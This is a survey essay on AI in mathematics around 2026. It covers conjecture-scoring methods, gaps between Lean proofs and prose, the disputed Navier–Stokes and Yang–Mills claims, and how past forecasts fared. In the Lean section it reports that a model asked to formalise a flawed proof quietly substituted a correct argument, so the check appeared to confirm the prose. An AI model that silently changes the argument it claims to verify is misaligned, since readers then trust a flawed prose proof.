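B_Q(x) + 2

for any such Q and any x from 7 upwards. Das checked this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 up to x = 1,000,000 and thinks it is probably true in general.

The statement fails for Q = 2,310 and x = 13. Since 2,310 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, 13 is the only prime up to 13 that doesn't divide Q. No two groups can then both contain a prime, so B_Q(13) = 0. But there are three twin pairs up to 13 (3 and 5, 5 and 7, 11 and 13), which is more than 0 + 2. Das does mention that the constant 2 might be too small for larger Q. A larger constant wouldn't make the statement true unless there are only finitely many twin primes, because Q can be the product of all the primes up to x, and B_Q(x) is then always zero.

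Das's score for non-triviality doesn't test whether a conjecture is true. It starts from 18 well-known open problems about primes, to which Das gave marks from 1 to 10 for six features. These include the number of known results that assume the conjecture, the strength of the methods a proof would need, and how easily a computer can check examples. The Riemann hypothesis has ten for everything. For a new conjecture, a program compares its wording with the 18 and takes a weighted average of their marks, giving most weight to the most similar, and then refines the comparison using those estimated marks. It then calculates

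d² = (θ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − m)

where θ is the list of six marks, m is the average list for the 18 problems, and Σ describes how the marks vary together. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a list of marks is. The score is the share of the 18 problems whose distance is no greater.

A conjecture with typical marks therefore scores low, however deep it is. Chowla's conjecture scores 0, although Das says it is widely regarded as harder and deeper than the Riemann hypothesis, which scores 1. Das says that a low score doesn't mean a conjecture is trivial, so the score is hard to use as a measure of non-triviality.

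New conjectures also get their marks from the famous ones they resemble, and most false or pointless variants of a famous conjecture resemble it. The false conjecture above received 6.07 out of 10 for the number of results that build on it, although it had only just appeared. A trivial statement about twin primes could get similar marks because of its vocabulary. A really new idea can't receive marks outside the range of the 18 problems, so the score would underestimate it, as Das acknowledges.

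### Measuring interest

In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) hypothesize that a theorem is useful if it helps to compress the set of all provable statements. A new theorem is worth adding to a library of theorems if it brings many more statements within k proof steps of the library without making the library much longer. Adding the fact that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 helps very little, while adding the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² puts the sum of the first million odd numbers one step away. Joining many theorems with "and" doesn't help, because the combined statement is as long as the separate ones.

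The proposal explains why mathematicians prefer general results without appealing to anyone's taste. The difficulty is deciding which statements to count, because there are infinitely many provable statements and nearly all of them are dull. If they all count equally, a theorem could earn a high score by shortening endless pointless calculations. Bengio and Whitammer also suggest a related measure that is easier to test, which is how well a program that learns from the library can predict which other statements are provable. They suggest testing this on part of mathlib, Lean's main library, but people chose what went into mathlib, so the result would still depend on human taste.

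Their measure also gives credit for a theorem's consequences, which aren't always the reason people care about it. Fermat's Last Theorem has few important consequences of its own, and mathematicians value it largely because of the theory developed to prove it.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate contest problems for interest and difficulty on scales from 0 to 100. Each model's average interest ratings for the problems explained between about 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in the human averages. The averages from one half of the people explained 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so some models predicted people's average interest ratings about as well as other people did.

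The models did worse at reproducing the disagreement among people. The average distance ratings would have to move to make one group match another was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, and between 12.4 and 21.9 points for the individual models. A pool of several models came much closer to the human spread. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched people's only weakly, in a comparison that used a separate survey of 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

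The most important result for choosing conjectures is that difficulty and interest were more closely linked in the reasoning models' ratings than in people's. A person's ratings of difficulty explained, on average, 47 per cent of the variation in the same person's ratings of interest, compared with 90 per cent or more for the reasoning models. A system that relies on such a model's judgment would tend to choose hard problems whether or not they were interesting. The study used only 18 problems for this comparison, all elementary by research standards, so the exact figures may not apply to conjectures.

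Many automatic filters have the same bias towards difficulty. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding problems with high "problem taste". The system scores candidates for depth, novelty and significance, then checks that Lean can read each statement and that Lean's automatic tools can't immediately find or prove it. All 20 candidates passed all the Lean checks, so the checks couldn't help anyone choose among them. A false or pointless statement could also pass.

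### Who supplied the question

One could object that people supplied the broad question in every case. Davila chose graphs, and people chose the invariants in the table. Zeng's team chose five problems that mathematicians already considered important. Long's team chose the collections of papers and problems, and Das chose twin primes. Mishra and colleagues make the same point about FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

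The objection is correct, but human mathematicians often start the same way. If a doctoral student received Stanley's question about Schubert structure constants and came back with a theorem about the limits of projection tests, most people would say the student had chosen a question. By that standard, PatternMiner has automated part of that choice, namely deciding what to try next within a problem. It did not do so reliably, since the agent kept looking for larger examples until somebody told it to look for a general rule.

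There is no evidence yet that any of these systems can identify a new subject that other people will want to study. Establishing that would take years, and most of the conjectures, except TxGraffiti's, are too recent. Davila or Brimkov was the lead author on at least five of the nine proofs, so some of the interest in TxGraffiti's conjectures came from people already involved with the project. But an open conjecture from 2017, about a process in which colour spreads through a graph, has led to several papers on special cases, including at least one whose lead author was not among the three people who wrote about the system.

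## 2026: checking and explaining machine proofs

In a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao predicted that without "suitable policy and cultural changes" mathematics would pass from an era of scarce proofs to one of abundant proofs. The prediction appeared on a slide quoted in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026). He worries that results will arrive faster than people can process them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Somebody still has to check each proof, explain it clearly and fit it into textbooks and broader theories. Tao expects people to keep deciding which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for.

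If he is right, finished proofs are accumulating faster than the next stage can handle them. If the average manuscript in OpenAI's October release had 80 pages and a specialist could check five pages a day (both figures are invented), one person would need about 52 working years to check all 722.

### What it costs to check a result

However, people don't always have to read everything. Checking the Jacobian counterexample was quick and straightforward, according to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), and anyone can repeat the computation without trusting its source.

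Lean checks the steps of a formal proof, so people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The theorem states only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and a person can compare that with the Lean version in minutes.

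A long prose proof takes a lot of work to check, because specialists have to follow all of it and only a handful may be able to. When a laboratory publishes a prose proof and a Lean proof together, the Lean proof is not necessarily a check on the prose proof.

### What Lean leaves open

If Lean accepts a proof with no added axioms and no steps marked as missing, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules. People must still decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and whether the accompanying prose proof is correct.

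Definitions can change a statement's meaning without causing an error. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a text defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. If 0 counts as a natural number, no such n exists, because every number is itself plus 0. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts a theorem about 1/(n + 1), which evaluates to 1, even though the text has not defined any number. Collas describes a real project whose members discovered halfway through that a convention of this kind had changed their theorem.

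He suggests asking who wrote the formal statement and whether they fixed it before the model started. If one system writes both the statement and the proof, a successful Lean check shows mostly that the two are consistent. Having more models check the translation may not be enough. In spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Its paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

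Even when the formal statement is right, the prose proof can be wrong. Here is an invented proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n²: "Any n consecutive odd numbers add up to n². The first n odd numbers are consecutive, so they add up to n²." The theorem is true, but the proof's first sentence is false, because 3 + 5 is 8, not 4. If someone asks a model to translate this proof into Lean, Lean won't accept that sentence, so the model may try other arguments until one works, perhaps induction. The theorem then has a valid formal proof, but the prose proof still depends on a false claim. A reader who trusts the prose because of the Lean proof might use that claim elsewhere.

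Bastounis and colleagues produced the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the polynomial equals 1 there. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

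### The Navier–Stokes claim

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time.

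The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever in unbounded space. Statement B is the same claim for space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that, in the same two settings, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth.

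On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) states that the result holds for every fixed viscosity, and that a companion result establishes a singularity without any force for the Euler equations, which have no viscosity. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), calls the proof a solution to the prize problem. That is a fair description under the Clay rules, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without a force, which are still open.

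Because a force is allowed, one can choose the flow first and calculate the force afterwards, since the equation gives f once u and p are known. The difficulty is making the velocity infinite while f stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, spinning faster as its core shrinks. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the terms for acceleration, momentum, pressure and viscosity all become very large but cancel, which keeps the force smooth. The proof must also rule out a second, well-behaved flow under the same force, because C and D are claims that no smooth solution exists.

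#### How OpenAI's agents produced it

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It ran an internal model on all six remaining problems, so the number of attempts is known, at least when counted by problem. Different groups of agents worked on A, B, C and D. This division didn't reveal whether to look for a proof of smoothness or for a singularity, whereas a prompt that asks for a counterexample does.

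The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 running at once. After 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, the agents had a proof, which GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify. OpenAI gave no exact cost. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate of $22 million at customer prices, while *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million.

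The agents' independence is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted their own singularity results, including one for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing about their progress. He asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions but got no answer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

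According to the same article, OpenAI says that its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* instead reports that an OpenAI investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders can't check either statement without the training data. Even the rumour was a small hint that a problem of this kind was within reach.

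#### Where the paper and the Lean proof differ

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of OpenAI's 166-page paper with its Lean code and found two substantial mismatches.

One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in Lemma 8.6. The operator N differentiates a function F of two periodic variables in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The paper's lemma bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

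The reason is clear if F is written as a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Reversing N divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be close to zero. For k = (12, −5), it is about −0.03. The division enlarges each wave by at most a factor proportional to 1 + |k|, so the paper's four extra derivatives leave a sum of terms like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof uses fourth powers instead, which require a fifth derivative. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so both arguments work. Lean has not checked the paper's version of the lemma, but this mismatch is no reason to think it's false.

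The other mismatch comes from the part of the proof that rules out a second flow. Let w and π be the differences in velocity and pressure between two supposed solutions. The proof needs to limit the effect of π near the edge of a ball whose radius is proportional to R. If A measures how sharply w varies in the ball and B measures how large w is there, the paper's limit is

(C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]

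and the Lean code's limit is

C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)],

where C is a constant that need not be the same in both. The final terms match, but only the Lean version depends on A. The paper relies on a published theorem about certain operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using a more elementary fact, which introduces a derivative of w and therefore A. The Lean version is also stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment. These are different arguments for the same step.

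When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to each passage, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. They still had to check the prose and the code by hand, which they call "highly time consuming".

People who formalise proofs often change a bound or substitute an easier argument, so two such differences in 166 pages are not alarming in themselves. But they show that the Lean proof can't be relied on as a line-by-line check of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

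The study also claims, more generally, that faithful translation is in the worst case harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Neither a program nor a human referee can decide for every possible text whether all its definitions make sense, because some definitions depend on whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. The theorem doesn't rule out people and machines together checking a particular paper.

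#### Where the claim stands

*From Solvers to Research* treats formal acceptance, an independent mathematical argument, priority and peer review as separate facts. The Navier–Stokes result has formal acceptance. Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) on the day of the announcement. The Clay Institute was more reserved three days later, writing that it shared in the excitement as mathematicians contemplated the announcement. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

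Statements C and D are therefore very probably true, but it is less certain that the 166 pages prove them. The agents found and formalised a proof in 105 hours. At the end of October, after more than seven calendar weeks, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, though nobody has recorded how many hours specialists spent reading it.

### A proof that its checkers don't fully understand

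In the next case, OpenAI separated checking from understanding almost completely. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of the problem is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The second half, whether the theory excludes massless particles, is still open.

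A committee of five outside physicists spent about two weeks on the result and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, the committee checked that the formal version matched the problem. It published that version, which has around a million lines, but not the model's 1,147-page prose proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

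This is good evidence that finding a proof is no longer always the slow step, and that checking needn't be slow if there is a formal version and a few experts to read the statement. The remaining slow step is understanding the proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says the proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. On his account, a shortage of people delayed the proof more than a missing idea did. A shortage of readers could also delay its explanation.

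### What mathematicians asked of OpenAI

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence formed in September 2026 to advise OpenAI on such releases. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose members reportedly include Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) quotes the group's request that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. The group's other recommendations were for laboratories that continue.

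| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in its release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an unreleased model |
| Publish results promptly | Published them weeks after announcing that it had more than 100 |
| Use established academic channels where possible | Used its own public repository, and was considering sites hosted by the community |
| Name the model | Did not |
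| Disclose the prompts | Did not, apart from the few that Leech and colleagues found |
| Disclose the computing costs | Gave estimates, including an average per result |
| Don't treat results as marketing for models | Hard to judge from outside |

OpenAI also published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and the number of problems it had tried, according to International Business Times.

Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, wants mathematics to adopt the standards of experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to describe exactly how they got the result. Some of his readers objected that nobody asks a human mathematician to document an inspiration, and that a proof can be checked without its history. They are right about correctness, but Woit wants the history recorded to let other people use the same methods and to settle who deserves credit.

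The Yang–Mills release is harder to reconcile with the advice to publish promptly. The committee wanted to be convinced before it released anything, which is understandable after OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October manuscripts. But the committee withheld the prose even after it was satisfied, and Mint reports that nobody has given a reason. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

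### Whether machines can explain what they prove

Collas, following William Thurston, holds that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are by-products. Collas points out that Lean can catch errors at any scale, but does not do a referee's other job, which is to work out how an argument relates to the rest of the field so that other people can build on it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed, also says that proofs are valuable both for their certainty and for showing why their conclusions are true.

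Fast results can reduce understanding, and this happened before AI. Early in his career, Thurston proved so much about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other people left the subject within a couple of years. Colleagues were advising one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", though he thought plenty was left to discover. Gowers fears the same on a larger scale. He thinks that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community really understands it.

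These are good reasons to value understanding, but they don't show that people must do the explaining. If understanding means human understanding, as Collas stipulates, no list of theorems can supply it, whether people or machines proved them. A person could still gain it from a machine's explanation, as a student does from a textbook. Some already use models to learn. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, says he once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether an unfamiliar tool would help him. Now AI directs him to the results he needs. Daniel Litt, in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, expects to be doing the best work of his life in five years because of such tools. Collas himself says that a doctoral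 student can now test an intuition in afternoons instead of months.

There is less evidence about how well models explain their own new proofs, and it is mixed. Collas notes that the referees in First Proof's second round judged exposition as well as correctness. But a proof could pass without conveying the main idea, as happened with the lattice problem. OpenAI's longer papers have a worse reputation. Hindustan Times calls the recent output of AI laboratories "almost impenetrable to human minds".

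According to The Decoder, people adapted the unit-distance proof within a week, far sooner than the years Collas allows for digesting a result. But nine experts had rewritten the argument, so the speed is little evidence of how clearly the model explained it.

Good machine-written explanations would also need willing readers. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the Leiden Declaration, says in a statement reported by The Next Web that he thinks about mathematics without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

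Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could give two groups of graduate students the same new theorem, one with a specialist's explanation and the other with a model's, and then ask both to prove a related result that neither explanation mentions. If the students with the model's explanation did as well as the others, people would still need time to understand new theorems, but they would no longer have to wait for a human expert to explain them.

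## Forecasts from 2020 to 2023 compared with what happened

Before machines could prove much, people disagreed about when a machine would reach a given standard, what kind of system it would be, and what work would be left for people. Forecasts of speed address the first question, and forecasts of form address the other two. Someone can be right about speed and wrong about form, or the reverse.

### A superhuman mathematician by 2029

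In a July 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that "in the next decade, we will see machines to surpass humans in general reasoning". He thought the best way to get there was to first build a superhuman mathematician that would learn by translating ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The published version, Szegedy (2020), kept the title but predicted only that machines would "rival" people "in the coming years".

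The original ten-year forecast runs until July 2029. The mathematical part looks likely to prove right, since by autumn 2026 models had settled old problems that specialists in several fields had failed to solve. But there is no agreed test of general reasoning, so the rest may still be impossible to score in 2029.

In September 2020, a programmer made a cautious forecast in *Agda and machine learning* (mechvel, 2020), a post on a mailing list for the proof language Agda. He wrote that chess grandmasters treated programs as authorities, but no mathematician would yet ask one how to prove a theorem. He doubted that any existing prover could show that two standard sorting methods always give the same result. He expected provers that could handle harder algebra problems in about 20 to 40 years, between 2040 and 2060. AlphaProof was solving Olympiad problems in 2024.

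### Contest problems

MATH is a benchmark of problems from school mathematics contests. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9 per cent of them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years, and reviewed the first two in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). A later score comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where Barnett (2021) had posed a similar question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

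| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

In 2022, models had almost reached the score forecast for 2025. The first forecast, 12.7 per cent, was so far off partly by chance, because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7 per cent to 50.3 per cent on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, that forecast would have been too high. The forecasts for later years were far too low in any case.

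People who took Minerva into account made much more accurate forecasts. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following June. The result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament held that year with 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters at first gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 per cent, because they hadn't foreseen Minerva. The AI specialists' final median forecast was 80 per cent, and they gave a 5 per cent chance of a score above 95 per cent. The best score at the end of 2024 was 94.8 per cent, just below that threshold.

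### A gold medal at the Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that Olympiad under contest conditions. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16.

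A standard way to compare two forecasters is to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none had, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

One bit is weak evidence. Events with a probability of 8 per cent happen about one time in twelve, and Christiano thought it reasonable to update very little on a question neither man had thought about much.

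Yudkowsky and Christiano had also been slightly vague about when the AI had to exist. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred to require that the AI exist before the contest. After the July 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

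Christiano put the chance of a harder achievement, solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads, at under 4 per cent. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. In 2025 both gold-medal models failed on problem 6. Christiano's forecast was therefore right, though AlphaProof's 2024 result might have made it wrong under a simpler definition.

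The oldest of these Olympiad forecasts, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, is still hard to score because it asks about open-source AI, and the models that succeeded in 2025 were closed. The question opened in March 2021 and was still unresolved when the forecasters' estimated date was 15 August 2026. The $500 wager in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, made after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, explicitly allowed closed models.

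| Forecast of speed | Made | Probability or year | Condition | Outcome | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy | July 2019 | By 2029 | Machines surpass people in general reasoning | Not due; strong in mathematics by 2026 | Unclear, for lack of a test |
| Szegedy, as published | 2020 | "The coming years" | Machines rival people in general reasoning | Strong in mathematics by 2026 | Unclear, with no deadline |
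| mechvel | September 2020 | 2040 to 2060 | Provers handle algebra harder than comparing two sorting methods | Happened by 2024 | Clear |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | August 2021 | 52% correct by June 2025 | Best score on MATH | 94.8% by January 2025 | Clear |
| Superforecasters, first stage | 2022 | 5% chance of more than 55% correct in 2024 | Best score on MATH | 94.8% by the end of 2024 | Clear |
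| Metaculus | Question opened March 2021 | August 2026, in a later estimate | An open-source AI wins Olympiad gold | Closed models reached gold in July 2025 | Unclear, because of the open-source condition |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | Gold by 2025, with an AI built before the contest | Happened in July 2025 | Clear |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | Clear |
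| Christiano | February 2022 | Under 4% | Hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | Did not happen | Fairly clear, given his rule |
| $500 wager | 2023 | By 2026 | Olympiad gold, closed models allowed | Happened in July 2025 | Fairly clear |

### A collaborator or a prover

Szegedy expected a system that proves theorems. He thought problem-solving at or above human level would follow soon after autoformalisation, and that mathematicians would then shift from "puzzle solving towards posing interesting questions". "Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI" (*Nature*, 2021) instead described a network that guides the intuition of a mathematician, who does the proving.

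The collaborator came first, in 2021, when neural networks helped to find the knot and permutation patterns. That was three years before AlphaProof's Olympiad result and more than four before the unit-distance disproof. Older programs had already proved new theorems by then, as Szegedy mentions in his draft. One had settled a problem about Pythagorean triples with a 200-terabyte proof. But those programs checked huge numbers of cases and couldn't reason about infinitely many.

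By 2026, most of the well-known results came from systems closer to Szegedy's prover. He was also right that people would keep posing most of the questions, at least until autumn 2026. He chose human mathematics as training material partly because he knew of no way to steer a search automatically towards interesting theorems. The systems that propose conjectures still haven't solved that problem.

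He was less accurate about the method. AlphaProof learnt from statements translated into Lean, much as he had imagined, but the gold-medal models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Formal proofs often came later, as a check.

Other people expected specialised tools to win at the Olympiad. A former silver medallist who had served on a contest jury replied to Christiano that a geometry solver could supply 14 of the 42 points and dedicated programs could help with certain equations, so gold might need only one or two more problems. Programs like these helped in 2024, but OpenAI's gold-medal score came from a general-purpose model. The medallist was right that winning gold would be much easier than solving the hardest problem.

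Someone replying to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* claimed that proving a major theorem autonomously would require quite different abilities from winning an Olympiad. Ten months after the Olympiad, another general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI may have changed its training in between, but the two abilities were evidently more similar than the reply suggested.

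| Forecast of form | Made | Outcome by autumn 2026 | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong provers will come through autoformalisation | Szegedy, 2019 | True of AlphaProof, but later models succeeded in prose | Mixed |
| People will shift from solving problems to posing them | Szegedy, 2019 | People posed nearly all the problems that models solved | Fairly clear so far |
| Specialised solvers could bring Olympiad gold within reach | Reply to Christiano, 2022 | A geometry system helped in 2024, but general-purpose models won gold | Fairly clear |
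| Major theorems need quite different abilities from contests | Reply to the $500 wager | General-purpose models did well at both within a year | Fairly clear, though the training is secret |

None of these four forecasts came with a probability. All the forecasts of speed were about reasoning or solving given problems. Nobody in the table forecast when a machine would find a pattern that mathematicians cared about, explain a proof or choose a good question, so their errors can't show whether people also underestimated how quickly machines would progress at those stages.

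Szegedy anticipated that a system that developed its own definitions might produce "alien mathematics", but he expected communication in natural language to help prevent this. Although the proofs of 2026 were written in prose, they were often hard to understand. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the counterexample but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

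### Forecasts made shortly before the results

Forecasts made just before a result are a useful check on people's later belief that they expected it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that prediction markets put the chance of an Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at under 20 per cent, on slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI's test. In June 2025, a month before the contest, Terence Tao said that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

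Other markets put the chance of gold above 20 per cent, although the result surprised many people. At an unknown date before the result, Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* listed related questions at 45 per cent for gold at the 2025 contest and 58 per cent for gold at any Olympiad by the end of 2025. In early 2022, one trader had pushed a market on Christiano's question down from 58 to 40 per cent, still far above Christiano's own forecast of 8 per cent.

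Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who later checked the unit-distance proof for OpenAI, publicly changed his mind. In March 2025 he bet that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers he judged comparable to the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to human experts'. He gave odds of 3 to 1, at which he would break even if AI had a 25 per cent chance of success, so he presumably thought the chance was lower.

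In a January 2026 conversation, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (Litt, Burnham and Ho, 2026), he said he expected the systems of the time to settle some mildly interesting conjectures if they had something like a million attempts. He defined a mildly interesting conjecture as one that somebody has stated in print and, ideally, spent a few hours on. He put the systems' usual level at about that of a contest problem.

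A few weeks later, he revised his forecast, writing "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). This is consistent with his January assessment, which was about existing systems, because the bet runs until 2030. But Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, considers that assessment obsolete by May, when OpenAI announced the unit-distance disproof.

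Progress could also surprise people inside the companies. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quotes Thang Luong of Google DeepMind in May as saying that his company's models could not yet manage a hundred-page proof. OpenAI released its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in September. After OpenAI's ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including some of the Millennium problems, though he added "yet". Luong and Brown were describing current abilities, so their statements are easy to defend, but readers who took them as forecasts for the next few months would have been wrong.

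At least one late forecast was close. In a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual best score was 40.7 per cent.

### What the errors show

Most of the clear errors are in the same direction: people expected machine mathematics to take longer than it did. It would be a mistake to treat each one as separate evidence. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted four benchmarks in 2021, and for 2022 two of the results fell outside the range to which they had given 90 per cent. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been

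1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05.

But the two misses were MATH and a test of general knowledge, and better language models improve scores on both. Fairly good forecasters could have missed both by failing to foresee that one development. Nor did the forecasters underestimate AI everywhere, since progress was slower than they predicted on another of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference.

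The record also doesn't show that the boldest forecast is usually the best. These forecasts have attracted attention partly because mathematics advanced so quickly, and a collection of forecasts about self-driving cars might favour the sceptics. People were accurate when they extrapolated one year ahead from a recent result, as Steinhardt did in 2022, but one new method was enough to make forecasts several years ahead wrong.

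### Whether success in mathematics will carry over

The speed of progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to other sciences. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* attributes much of that progress to automatic supervision. A program can check a model's answers, as Lean did for AlphaProof, so the model can train on millions of attempts without a person checking them.

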